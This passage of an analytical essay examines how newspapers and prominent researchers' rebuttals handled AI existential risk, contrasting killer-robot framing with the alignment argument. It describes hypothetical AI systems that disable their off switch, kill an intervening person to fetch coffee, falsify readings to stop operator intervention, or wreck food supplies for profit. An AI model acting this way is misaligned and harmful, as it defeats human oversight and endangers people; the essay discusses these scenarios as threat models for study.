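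Despite that average, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. AI coverage also grew overall. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, the proportion of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016. Even if the share about loss of control had stayed the same over those years, a regular reader would have come across about four times as many such articles. A researcher could therefore have correctly noticed that these stories were multiplying but still been mistaken in thinking they were typical.

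Fast and Horvitz defined the category broadly, as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. An article about a vengeful robot and an article about a badly specified goal would both have counted, so we can't tell from the rise which kind readers were getting. One article counted as evidence of rising public fear was a 2009 report on the discussions of the Asilomar panel, which had wanted to reassure the public.

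The labels are also rough, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts about loss of control, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to one newspaper or a result of careless labelling.

### The few stories that mattered

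Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, looked more directly at how the press handled AI risk. They sampled 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. The main topic was business in 143 articles, threats from AI in 34, and science fiction in 15. Even if all 49 articles in the last two groups had been about killer robots, they would have made up only 12% of the sample.

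They also rated how specifically each article described the risks it mentioned, on a three-point scale. Newspapers were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, but vaguer about threats to human existence and AI running out of control. This difference may be the most useful result in these studies for judging the causal claim. Readers of a vague article learn that scientists fear extinction but not how it would happen, and those who have seen *The Terminator* already have a scenario in mind. But the articles could also be vague because the scientists themselves were, as Hawking and his co-authors were in the *Transcendence* article.

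The sample provides little evidence about the months that matter most. Chuan and colleagues drew articles in proportion to how many appeared each year, and there was still little coverage in the middle of the decade. Only about ten of their 399 articles date from 2014 and 24 from 2015, and most of those had nothing to do with Hawking, Musk or the open letter.

More recent research has the same difficulty. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37%. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except in articles that criticised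 the idea as unrealistic.

The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed had asked for stories about the limited AI that existed instead of fantasies about superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues point out that these three newspapers were already printing such stories. They also found that benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product described, against 12% of articles that quoted no one with a stake. Even so, few of the 208 articles made grandiose claims for AI, and more of them described it as falling short of earlier promises.

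A larger study gives the researchers' complaint less support than it first appears to. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and argued that alarmist language in the news feeds public fear. According to Such Science's summary, 39.7% of the headlines were negative and about 11% were specifically frightening. One of the summary's examples of a frightening headline is "AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses", from an article that was evidently arguing against the fear of doomsday. Sorting headlines by their emotional language groups this article with the warnings it rejects.

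All of these averages can hide large changes in how the press covers existential risk, because so few articles discuss it. Imagine 100 articles about AI, of which 97 are mildly positive, scoring 0.2 on a scale like Google's, and three are terrifying stories about machines exterminating humanity, scoring −0.9. The average is 0.167. Now replace the three with calm explanations of the alignment argument that also score 0.2. The average rises to 0.2, a difference nobody would notice, although every article about existential risk has changed completely. The proportion is plausible. Of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that Fast and Horvitz collected, 231 mentioned loss of control, a little under 3%.

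Testing the first step of the causal claim properly would require collecting only the stories about AI risk, including their pictures, and recording whether each one mentioned consciousness, hostility or robots, and whether it explained how a flawed goal could cause harm. The studies above weren't designed to do that. Their results refute the belief that the press was generally hostile to AI, but the press could still have nearly always got AI risk wrong.

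They also don't refute the second step, because researchers acted on what they believed about the coverage. An AI researcher in 2015 saw the articles that friends forwarded to him, with a picture of a metal skull at the top, rather than a representative sample of the New York Times. When a reporter called to ask about Hawking, the researcher had those articles in mind.

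## How public rebuttals answered robots and consciousness

Reporters covering Hawking's and Musk's warnings soon had several rebuttals to quote. In November 2014 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published an essay on his next company's website telling readers to relax. Robohub reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Oren Etzioni, head of the new Allen Institute for AI, wrote another rebuttal that year, and Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes its central passage. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute to work on the benefits of AI and, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, to counter warnings about its dangers.

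Journalists also interviewed AI researchers. In January 2015, Erik Sofge asked several about superintelligence for *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* in Popular Science. In February, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the interview that became Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. A week later, Sherman (2015) collected reassuring comments from five people in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* for Fortune.

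In January 2016, Yoshua Bengio answered questions for Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). Chris Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, spoke to the Guardian that spring, and Gorey's *AI expert* (2016) reported his remarks. In April 2017, Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who led Facebook's AI laboratory, gave Axios an interview, *Facebook's Yann LeCun*.

These eight texts were chosen for their prominence, so they can't show how common their arguments were among researchers. The press returned to the same few people. Euronews (2015), for example, used Brooks's eight-month-old essay for a paragraph headed "Opponents". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that such articles kept quoting "cherry-picked" sceptics like Ng and LeCun. He replied with an equally unrepresentative list of ten living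 researchers who took the danger seriously, including Russell, Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

### Eight texts compared

The table compares what the eight texts say worried people believe, whether those beliefs involve robots, malice or consciousness, whether the texts mention a badly specified goal, and what reasons for calm, if any, they give that don't depend on rejecting films about killer machines.

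| Text | What worried people supposedly believe | Robots, malice or consciousness? | A badly specified goal? | Reason that stands without the film scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks in Robohub, 2014 | Malevolent AI may be near | Yes, all three | No | Machines understand almost nothing about the world, and will take centuries to do so |
| Etzioni, 2014, passage in Marginal Revolution | A smart computer will develop its own goals and will | Yes, free will | No | Intelligence does not bring autonomy with it |
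| Sofge in Popular Science, 2015 | Superintelligence could appear suddenly | Yes, "monstrous sentience" and demons | No | Nobody is close to building it, and it won't happen by accident |
| Ng in Splinter, 2015 | Software will "turn evil" | Yes, malice and sentience | No | It is too far off for useful work now |
| Hawkins, Horvitz and Littman in Sherman, 2015 | Machines will wake up, or people will lose control of them | Yes, in two of the three | Nearly, in Littman's power grids | No intelligence explosion for decades; developers will take care |
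| Bengio in Knight, 2016 | AI is advancing very fast and may soon improve itself | Only a remark about science fiction | No | Machines learn slowly, and only in narrow areas |
| Bishop in Gorey, 2016 | Terminators and Skynet will end humanity | Yes | No | The danger is decades away, and alarm could cost people the benefits |
| LeCun in Axios, 2017 | Computers will have human failings such as greed | Yes, malice | Yes, but the interviewer raised it | Laws, checks and careful engineering |

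Seven of the eight rebuttals attack a worry that involves robots, malice or consciousness. Only one discusses a badly specified goal, and only because the interviewer brought it up. This is good evidence for the third step of the causal claim, at least for prominent texts, because a newspaper reader who read about the concern only in these rebuttals would not have learned that the alignment argument existed.

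The last column is evidence against a simple version of the claim. All eight rebuttals contain a reason for calm that doesn't depend on the film scenario, and in six of them somebody says that dangerous AI is a long way off. Alexander, who was worried about AI himself, similarly thought the sceptics mostly repeated two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both.

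Michael Littman's contribution is the hardest to classify. Sherman quotes Littman, who had grown tired of questions about Skynet at his robot demonstrations, as warning about algorithmic traders crashing the economy and "sensitive power grids overreacting to fluctuations" and cutting off electricity to large numbers of people. Such a grid does harm without malice because its response isn't the one people needed, which is close to the first half of the alignment argument. Littman said worries like these should play a central role in how people develop AI, but he contrasted them with "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us", as though there were no risks in between.

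Several of these discussions also dealt with robots' bodies. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Dr. Oren Etzioni* (2017) summarises Etzioni's October 2017 lecture as a call to get beyond "hype and hysteria". In the lecture, Etzioni repeated Brooks's joke that anyone worried about the Terminator should just close the door, which depends on how bad robots were at opening doors. A year later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said a video of robots opening doorknobs showed "about where they are in development", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. Closing a door is a good defence against a humanoid robot but not against Littman's algorithmic traders, which don't need physical access to people.

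### Brooks on malevolent machines

Brooks's essay is one of the better-informed rebuttals and the clearest case of an author replacing the alignment argument with the film scenario. He began with recent articles in which prominent people had speculated about "the dangers of malevolent AI". He said the fear was an old one from the movies, and named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*. In each, he said, a computer concludes that people are unfit to be in charge and begins killing them.

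He then explained that deep learning could sort pictures into those with cats and those without, or tell from a sensor's readings that part of a jet engine was about to fail. It did not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals, and a machine that recognised cats did not understand what a cat was. Malevolent AI would need all of these abilities and more, because being evil towards humans takes both intent and an understanding of what humans want.

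Brooks drew his evidence from his own products. A Roomba can get around rearranged furniture and avoid falling down the stairs, but it can't distinguish a person from a table leg. Baxter, a factory robot, stops when it bumps into someone, but it can't recognize that this person and the one who trained it are both people. Researchers had spent decades trying to give machines common sense, with little success. Brooks concluded that worrying about AI that would be "intentionally evil to us" was fear-mongering and a waste of time.

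The replacement happens in the word "intentionally". If evil requires intent and machines have none, then machines won't be evil. But the power-plant controller in the earlier example polluted without intending to harm anyone, because its goal didn't account for pollution. Brooks came very close to this point when he wrote that the Roomba doesn't know its "real mission" is to clean people's houses. It responds to the sound of dirt in its airflow. A far more capable cleaner with the goal of hearing as much dirt as possible could do very well by emptying its bin onto the carpet and starting again. Brooks saw that what the Roomba measured differed from its mission, but he took this as a sign of the machine's limited intelligence.

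Most of Brooks's essay still holds without the word "malevolent". He wrote that to outwit people, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and a deep understanding of humans. A controller that falsifies its readings to keep its operators from intervening would also need much of this, whatever its motives. Brooks therefore had a real objection to the second half of the alignment argument, though he presented it as an argument about evil.

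Brooks's argument supports less than he claimed because it depends on how long the missing abilities would take to arrive. He estimated centuries. But he also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found experts no better than anyone else, and he concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That conclusion would make his own estimate a guess too.

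### Bengio on how machines learn

Knight asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio answered that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He complained about hype, but most of the hype he described was hopeful. He said journalists liked the story of a lone inventor making a breakthrough in a garage, and companies liked to say that AI was almost here and that they would be the ones to deliver it.

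Knight then asked a much better question, about whether AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio answered by describing how machine learning worked, rather than by saying that machines have no desire to improve themselves. He said that a system acquired information slowly and painstakingly from millions of examples, that any improvement was confined to a specialised task, and that the algorithms were nothing like "little virus things that are self-programming".

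This argument addresses a claim that many worried people did make, that a system could quickly become too capable to correct. It would count equally against fears of a hostile machine and of one calculating digits of pi. Bengio also pointed out that people still had to label the pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of images before a car could learn to recognise them, whereas humans and animals learn without such labels. He added that no machine could read a paragraph and then answer any question about it. Somebody who disagreed with him could have watched for progress on these problems.

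Science fiction came up only when Knight asked whether it felt odd to have to explain that AI wasn't about to take over the world. Bengio said the machines had been so stupid for years that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He said people now saw impressive demonstrations and connected them with films they had watched. When Knight suggested that the eventual consequences still deserved thought, Bengio said "Absolutely", but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

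Bengio's answer covered only AI as people built it "these days", a limit that readers of the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* noticed at the time. One reader thought he had dealt thoroughly with imminent danger but passed over danger that was not imminent. He also left open whether a more capable system with a flawed goal would be safe, a question Brooks appeared to have settled. Bengio's reason for calm depended on the techniques of the time, so it could change when they did, and he did change his mind after 2022.

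### The consciousness move

Many rebuttals argue roughly that machines won't turn on people because doing so would require a will of their own, which they don't have. Ng said most people he talked to didn't think the field was on the path to sentience. According to Slashdot's *Killer Robots Will Only Exist If We Are Stupid Enough*, the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt predicted that if problems arose, sentient machines going rogue would not be the cause.

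The argument that machines have no will works against the film scenario, because Skynet rebels and rebelling requires a will. But it has no force against the alignment argument, in which the danger comes from a machine doing what it was built to do.

Russell, the best-known defender of the alignment argument, rejected the film scenario as firmly as any of the sceptics. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he called Hollywood's theory of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" silly. He traced his own concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger Wiener described comes from people choosing the wrong purpose and doesn't require a conscious machine.

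The phrase "a will of its own" makes the rebuttal persuasive because it can mean several things, including conscious desire and the invention of ultimate goals that no designer supplied. The alignment argument depends on neither. Etzioni criticises people who assume that a smart computer "will create its own goals". Alexander replied that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that a machine keeping the goal it was given, including any flaws in that goal, is "exactly the problem".

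But "will" can also mean choosing one's own steps towards a goal without waiting for permission, and the alignment argument does need will in this sense. A program that only answers questions, and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, has far fewer ways to resist correction than one that runs a power plant. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is then a serious objection, since people could build very intelligent systems and give them little freedom to act. The headline of Pasovsky's (2018) interview with Etzioni, *Why Stereo Systems Won’t Turn into the Death Star*, similarly presents AI as an appliance. But the objection holds only if people actually limit that freedom, and a system that acts for itself is often more useful than one that has to ask. Etzioni's passage goes on to discuss free will and doesn't address this problem.

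The writer Ramez Naam made an economic version of the argument in Marginal Revolution. He asked who would buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might demand a raise or refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He argued that people would prefer a car that wasn't sentient but was extremely good at navigating and following spoken instructions. He is probably right about what people would buy, but an obedient car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might drive on the pavement, and it could do more harm the better it was at following the instruction as given.

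#### Self-preservation without an instinct

LeCun told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenario because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation, according to a Vanity Fair article reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In a 2018 interview quoted by AI Impacts, he said that the desire to take over the world correlates with testosterone, not intelligence.

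The remark is funny and may be partly true of people, but a machine needs no such drive to try to stay switched on, because staying on is an instrumental subgoal. Russell wrote in Scientific American that even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch.

Russell also proposed a way to remove the robot's incentive to disable its off switch, and it shows how little the problem has to do with consciousness. The robot would have the purpose of satisfying human values but be unsure what they are. For example, it might think an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disables the off switch and acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and a person stops it only when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by 4 if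 it lets itself be switched off.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, but still expects a 40% chance that the person will stop it. Leaving the switch alone gives 0.6 × 10 = 6, and disabling it gives 10. This robot does better by 4 if it resists. Neither robot has feelings or a survival instinct, and the person behaves the same way in both cases. Only the robot's certainty about its goal has changed. (The example assumes that the person judges correctly. If people often pressed the switch by mistake, even the uncertain robot could have reason to disable it.)

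Some writers invoked consciousness to dispute the alignment argument itself. In Scientific American in 2017, the science writer Michael Shermer, who was not an AI researcher, objected to the thought experiment of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He argued that if computers "want" to do something, they must have emotions. This takes "want" more literally than the people using it meant it. Chess players say that a program wants to protect its queen without supposing that it has emotions.

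People worried about AI risk added to the confusion, however, by constantly describing machines in words that suggest consciousness. In the same article in which he ridiculed evil machine consciousness, Russell wrote of a machine's "wish to preserve its own existence" and of a chess match against "very determined" machines. A hurried reader could easily think he meant a conscious machine like Skynet.

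Believing in machine consciousness didn't make people worried, either. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* reports that Eric Horvitz, the co-chair of the Asilomar panel, expected machine intelligence to reach a human-level consciousness but still thought people would not lose control of it. He was relying on developers to be "very proactive" about how they used AI. Russell was worried even though his argument didn't involve conscious machines, so consciousness wasn't what divided the two men.

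### The reasons that did not depend on robots

Ng's remark about Mars became the most famous line in these rebuttals. He told Splinter that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, once people had colonised the planet, but working on it now wasn't productive. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still using the comparison a year later, though he granted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about.

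Ng had technical grounds for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime, and were still much worse than human translators. Ng inferred that people must learn by some very different method, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This argument doesn't depend on AI turning evil, so the Mars comparison applies equally to worries that AI will pursue a badly specified goal.

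The comparison depends on the problem becoming visible in time. Settlers on Mars would see the crowding worsen each year, and it would not stop them from building more houses. In the alignment argument, a capable system might hide the problem or obstruct the repair. Alexander thought the real disagreement was between sceptics, who expected to deal with the danger when it arose, and worried people, who feared that events might move too fast for that.

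Ng also said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which is a fair reason for one researcher to do something else but a less convincing reason for everyone to do so. By 2016 Russell was pointing to existing work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from their choices.

Littman gave a different technical reason. His op-ed *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, published weeks after the open letter of January 2015, placed such fears in a tradition going back to the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) summarises his argument against runaway intelligence, which is based on the limits of computing. Many problems that intelligence has to solve are NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method finds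 one quickly in every case. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. On this argument, faster machines would bring disappointing gains in intelligence.

This is a real objection to an intelligence explosion. It is weaker against the alignment argument, because a dangerous machine would need only better answers than people can find, and people face the same hard problems. Still, Littman had considered a mechanism and explained why he thought it would fail, while readers of the quotation in Fortune saw only the part about computers waking up.

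LeCun's main argument was that robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes" and with no regard for safety. In the early 2016 Facebook post where he wrote this, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. According to City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, he said that he didn't consider an existential threat impossible, but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

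Here LeCun was denying the alignment argument's premise that designers would leave out something important and fail to catch it in time. The chatbots his own laboratory trained to bargain are evidence for both sides. Skilled researchers forgot to reward readable English, so such an omission doesn't require stupidity. But they noticed at once and fixed it, as LeCun would have expected. The disagreement is about whether people could still notice and fix an omission in a system that gained from not being fixed.

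In the same post, LeCun wrote that taking over the world would require an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, replied that he didn't know of anyone worried about malevolent AI, and that the concern was instrumental subgoals that happen to harm people. LeCun had marked the post as not entirely serious, but he wrote it on his own page, not in response to a reporter's question about the *Terminator*.

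### What interviewers asked and what they printed

In other cases reporters deserve part of the blame, since people will probably talk about whatever they are asked about. In a Popular Science commentary, Sofge mentions "killer machines" before quoting any researcher, and asks how anyone can build a prison for a demon "when demons aren't real". Bishop's remarks appeared in Gorey's article beneath a picture of a robot skull. Gorey paraphrased Bishop as saying that AI "becoming sentient" and shedding its human master was at least decades away, but the words he quoted don't mention sentience.

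Bishop did mention "Terminators and Skynet" in his quoted remarks. He feared that if people concentrated on them, they might end up "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". He wanted to protect the field from that image, not shut down safety research; he had signed the open letter of January 2015 himself. LeCun had shown a similar instinct before the headlines of 2014. In a 2013 post quoted by Slate Star Codex, he declared that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades" and had to be stopped.

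Editing also made some researchers look more dismissive than they were. Fortune's short quotation from Horvitz was purely reassuring, but in a longer radio interview, which Alexander quotes, Horvitz said the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios justified time and effort. He and other scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that could redesign itself, which directly concerns the second half of the alignment argument. LeCun said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very far away.

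A doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory gave a similar impression in reply to the 2016 forum post. The student, who had discussed the subject with Bengio several times, wrote that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved on this issue". If that is right, three of the field's most prominent public sceptics were becoming more open to the concern while they were supposedly teaching others to dismiss it.

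Interviewers' questions can't fully explain why the rebuttals focused on robots and consciousness. Brooks and Etzioni chose their own subjects, and Ng brought up sentience unprompted. When the Splinter interviewer asked whether AI might "create mischief in society" short of extinction, Ng replied that computers were becoming more intelligent but not conscious.

An Axios interview with Yann LeCun, just after he gave a talk in New York, came closest to testing these rebuttals. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported him as saying that machines as intelligent as humans were still decades off. He had also argued that fears of a takeover assume computers will have human failings, such as greed or a tendency to become violent when threatened. Backstage, the Axios interviewer described a case without any of these failings. A hedge fund programs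 a bot to maximise returns, and the bot finds that the best way is to buy a lot of food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply.

This was the first half of the alignment argument, stated plainly, and LeCun answered it by comparing AI to companies rather than by appealing to greed or testosterone. He said that most companies aren't good or evil either, since they just maximise profits, and that society has rules and laws to stop them from wrecking the economy. "It will be the same thing for AI," he said. He expected that making systems safe would take time, as it had with aeroplanes, and that the aim would be to make them reliable rather than to prevent a takeover.

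One can object that laws restrain companies because courts can punish the people who run them, whereas a bot able to destroy the world's food supply might do so before a court could act. LeCun didn't discuss that objection. But he remained unworried and still had a reply when somebody set the film scenario aside, so at least in his case, scepticism did not depend on the *Terminator*.

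## Debates in which critics met the alignment argument itself

LeCun's reply about the hedge-fund bot was a short answer to an Axios interviewer. In 2016 and 2019, Russell challenged prominent critics at greater length and in writing, so they had time to choose their replies. Between 2015 and 2018, sceptics also met people worried about AI risk at several public and private events.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

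In March 2016, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honoured for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it had one question, in which Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
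|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He opened by quoting alarming headlines from the Guardian and Newsweek, and traced many such stories to Bostrom's influence (Woord's *The Era of AI* reproduces the passage). He was trying to correct the press, as one would expect if the causal claim were true, but his evidence was a poll about when superintelligence would arrive.

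A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" gave no opinion about what superintelligence would do once it arrived. Someone who expected it in 2050 and saw a 30% chance of catastrophe would choose the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500 and saw almost no chance. Only the 20 fellows who said "never" ruled out a threat from superintelligence. Russell, one of the best-known researchers worried about AI, had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting his answer as evidence that experts weren't worried.

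Etzioni's headline followed from the dates only if a danger more than 25 years away is no threat. He called such dates "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Whether people can safely ignore a distant danger depends on how long they need to prepare for it. Russell later wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

Within weeks, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, made most of these objections in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify dismissing climate change, and that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was near. They also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear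 chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but it doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes.

Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat, but Müller and Bostrom had asked theirs. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This shows how widely those respondents shared the concern, which the poll's averages could not. However, the figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad, and only 29 of the most-cited authors had replied.

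Dafoe and Russell then stated the argument they thought Etzioni had avoided. They wrote that, despite what the media suggested, the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". It comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results are unpredictable and may be irreversible. In the power-plant example, the unpredictable result is the pollution nobody thought to include, and the irreversible one is the locked valve.

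Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks and assess the risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He said they still differed on many details and that "time will tell". He didn't defend drawing conclusions about danger from predicted dates, or say which part of the alignment argument was wrong.

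By the end of 2016 Etzioni knew that the worry didn't depend on consciousness, and had agreed that the press was getting Bostrom wrong. He remained a sceptic, and timing seems to have been a genuine reason, since he later described what would make the danger look closer. In an article summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed "canaries", warning signs that very capable AI was approaching, including programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

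### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American. They began with HAL and Skynet, and said the most common worry was that "power-hungry robots" would choose to seize control of the world. They thought this fear confused intelligence with the drive to dominate.

LeCun and Zador argued that people tend to associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Animals get their goals from instincts built by natural selection, which AI systems never went through. LeCun and Zador pointed out that orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. If humans had evolved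 from such animals, they suggested, we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance.

They also said that worrying about the *Terminator* distracted people from real risks, including new kinds of warfare, lost jobs and growing inequality. At worst, they said, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war but would "remain under our command".

Much of this is compatible with the alignment argument. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom finds this worrying because the goal might be a bad one, while LeCun and Zador found it reassuring because people would choose the goal. Their article doesn't consider what happens if people choose badly, and it doesn't mention instrumental subgoals.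 Taken alone, it is a clear example of a rebuttal that addresses the film scenario but not the alignment argument.

### The coffee robot

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter, Elliot Olds, told him that it missed the point. Olds wrote that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would interfere with its goal. He said he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Russell and Bengio then joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion that followed.

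Russell offered a small mathematical example using a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent's actions lead to new situations with known probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. His agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will intervene. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first. It therefore presses the button, and would do so for any chance of intervention above zero. Russell stressed that the robot had no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

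Zador questioned whether attacking people was the robot's best solution. He argued that it is risky because people retaliate and might build special robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a 5% chance that other people stop the robot, pressing is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and chooses 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural or likely one.

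Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem. In Russell's original problem, pressing the button was the best action, and the robot had no built-in emotions. He also objected to Zador's suggestion that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone, because a robot that nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

Russell's example shows that a machine can resist people without an evolved drive to dominate them, so the main argument of the Scientific American article doesn't establish its conclusion. Zador's objection shows that an instrumental subgoal doesn't always lead to violence, because what the robot does depends on which actions are available and the drawbacks of each.

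LeCun said that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it would be relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He listed several protections:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
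- Designers can include safeguards in the objective.
- They can add new terms to the objective when the machine does something they didn't foresee.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a person is vulnerable to a virus.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

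He still wrote of machines "turned evil", but none of these protections depends on whether a machine is conscious or hostile. The point about delivered coffee is sound for a task that ends, but not for Olds's stock-market program, which can always make more money. A safeguard in the objective would also work in Russell's example. If the designers subtract 0.5 for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 0.5 and the robot doesn't press it.

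### What remained in dispute

Once the participants had set aside consciousness and emotions, they agreed on more than one would expect from the article's title. Zador accepted that value alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun proposed that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He also wanted an easy way to train parts of the objective through interaction, much as parents teach children.

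The debaters disagreed about how hard it would be to get the objective right. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot capable of killing without also giving it guidelines. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute answered that there were too many caveats to add them all, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. For example, if a robot could protect its task in 100 harmful ways, and its designers had an independent 99% chance of thinking of each one, they would think of all 100 only about 37% of the time. LeCun's proposal to train the objective was partly an answer to this problem, since nobody would have to write the whole list by hand.

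LeCun also suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network learns by trying to fool another that judges its output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed judge goes wrong. He wrote that he wasn't afraid of a research challenge but could understand why others would worry about increasingly powerful AI with misaligned objectives.

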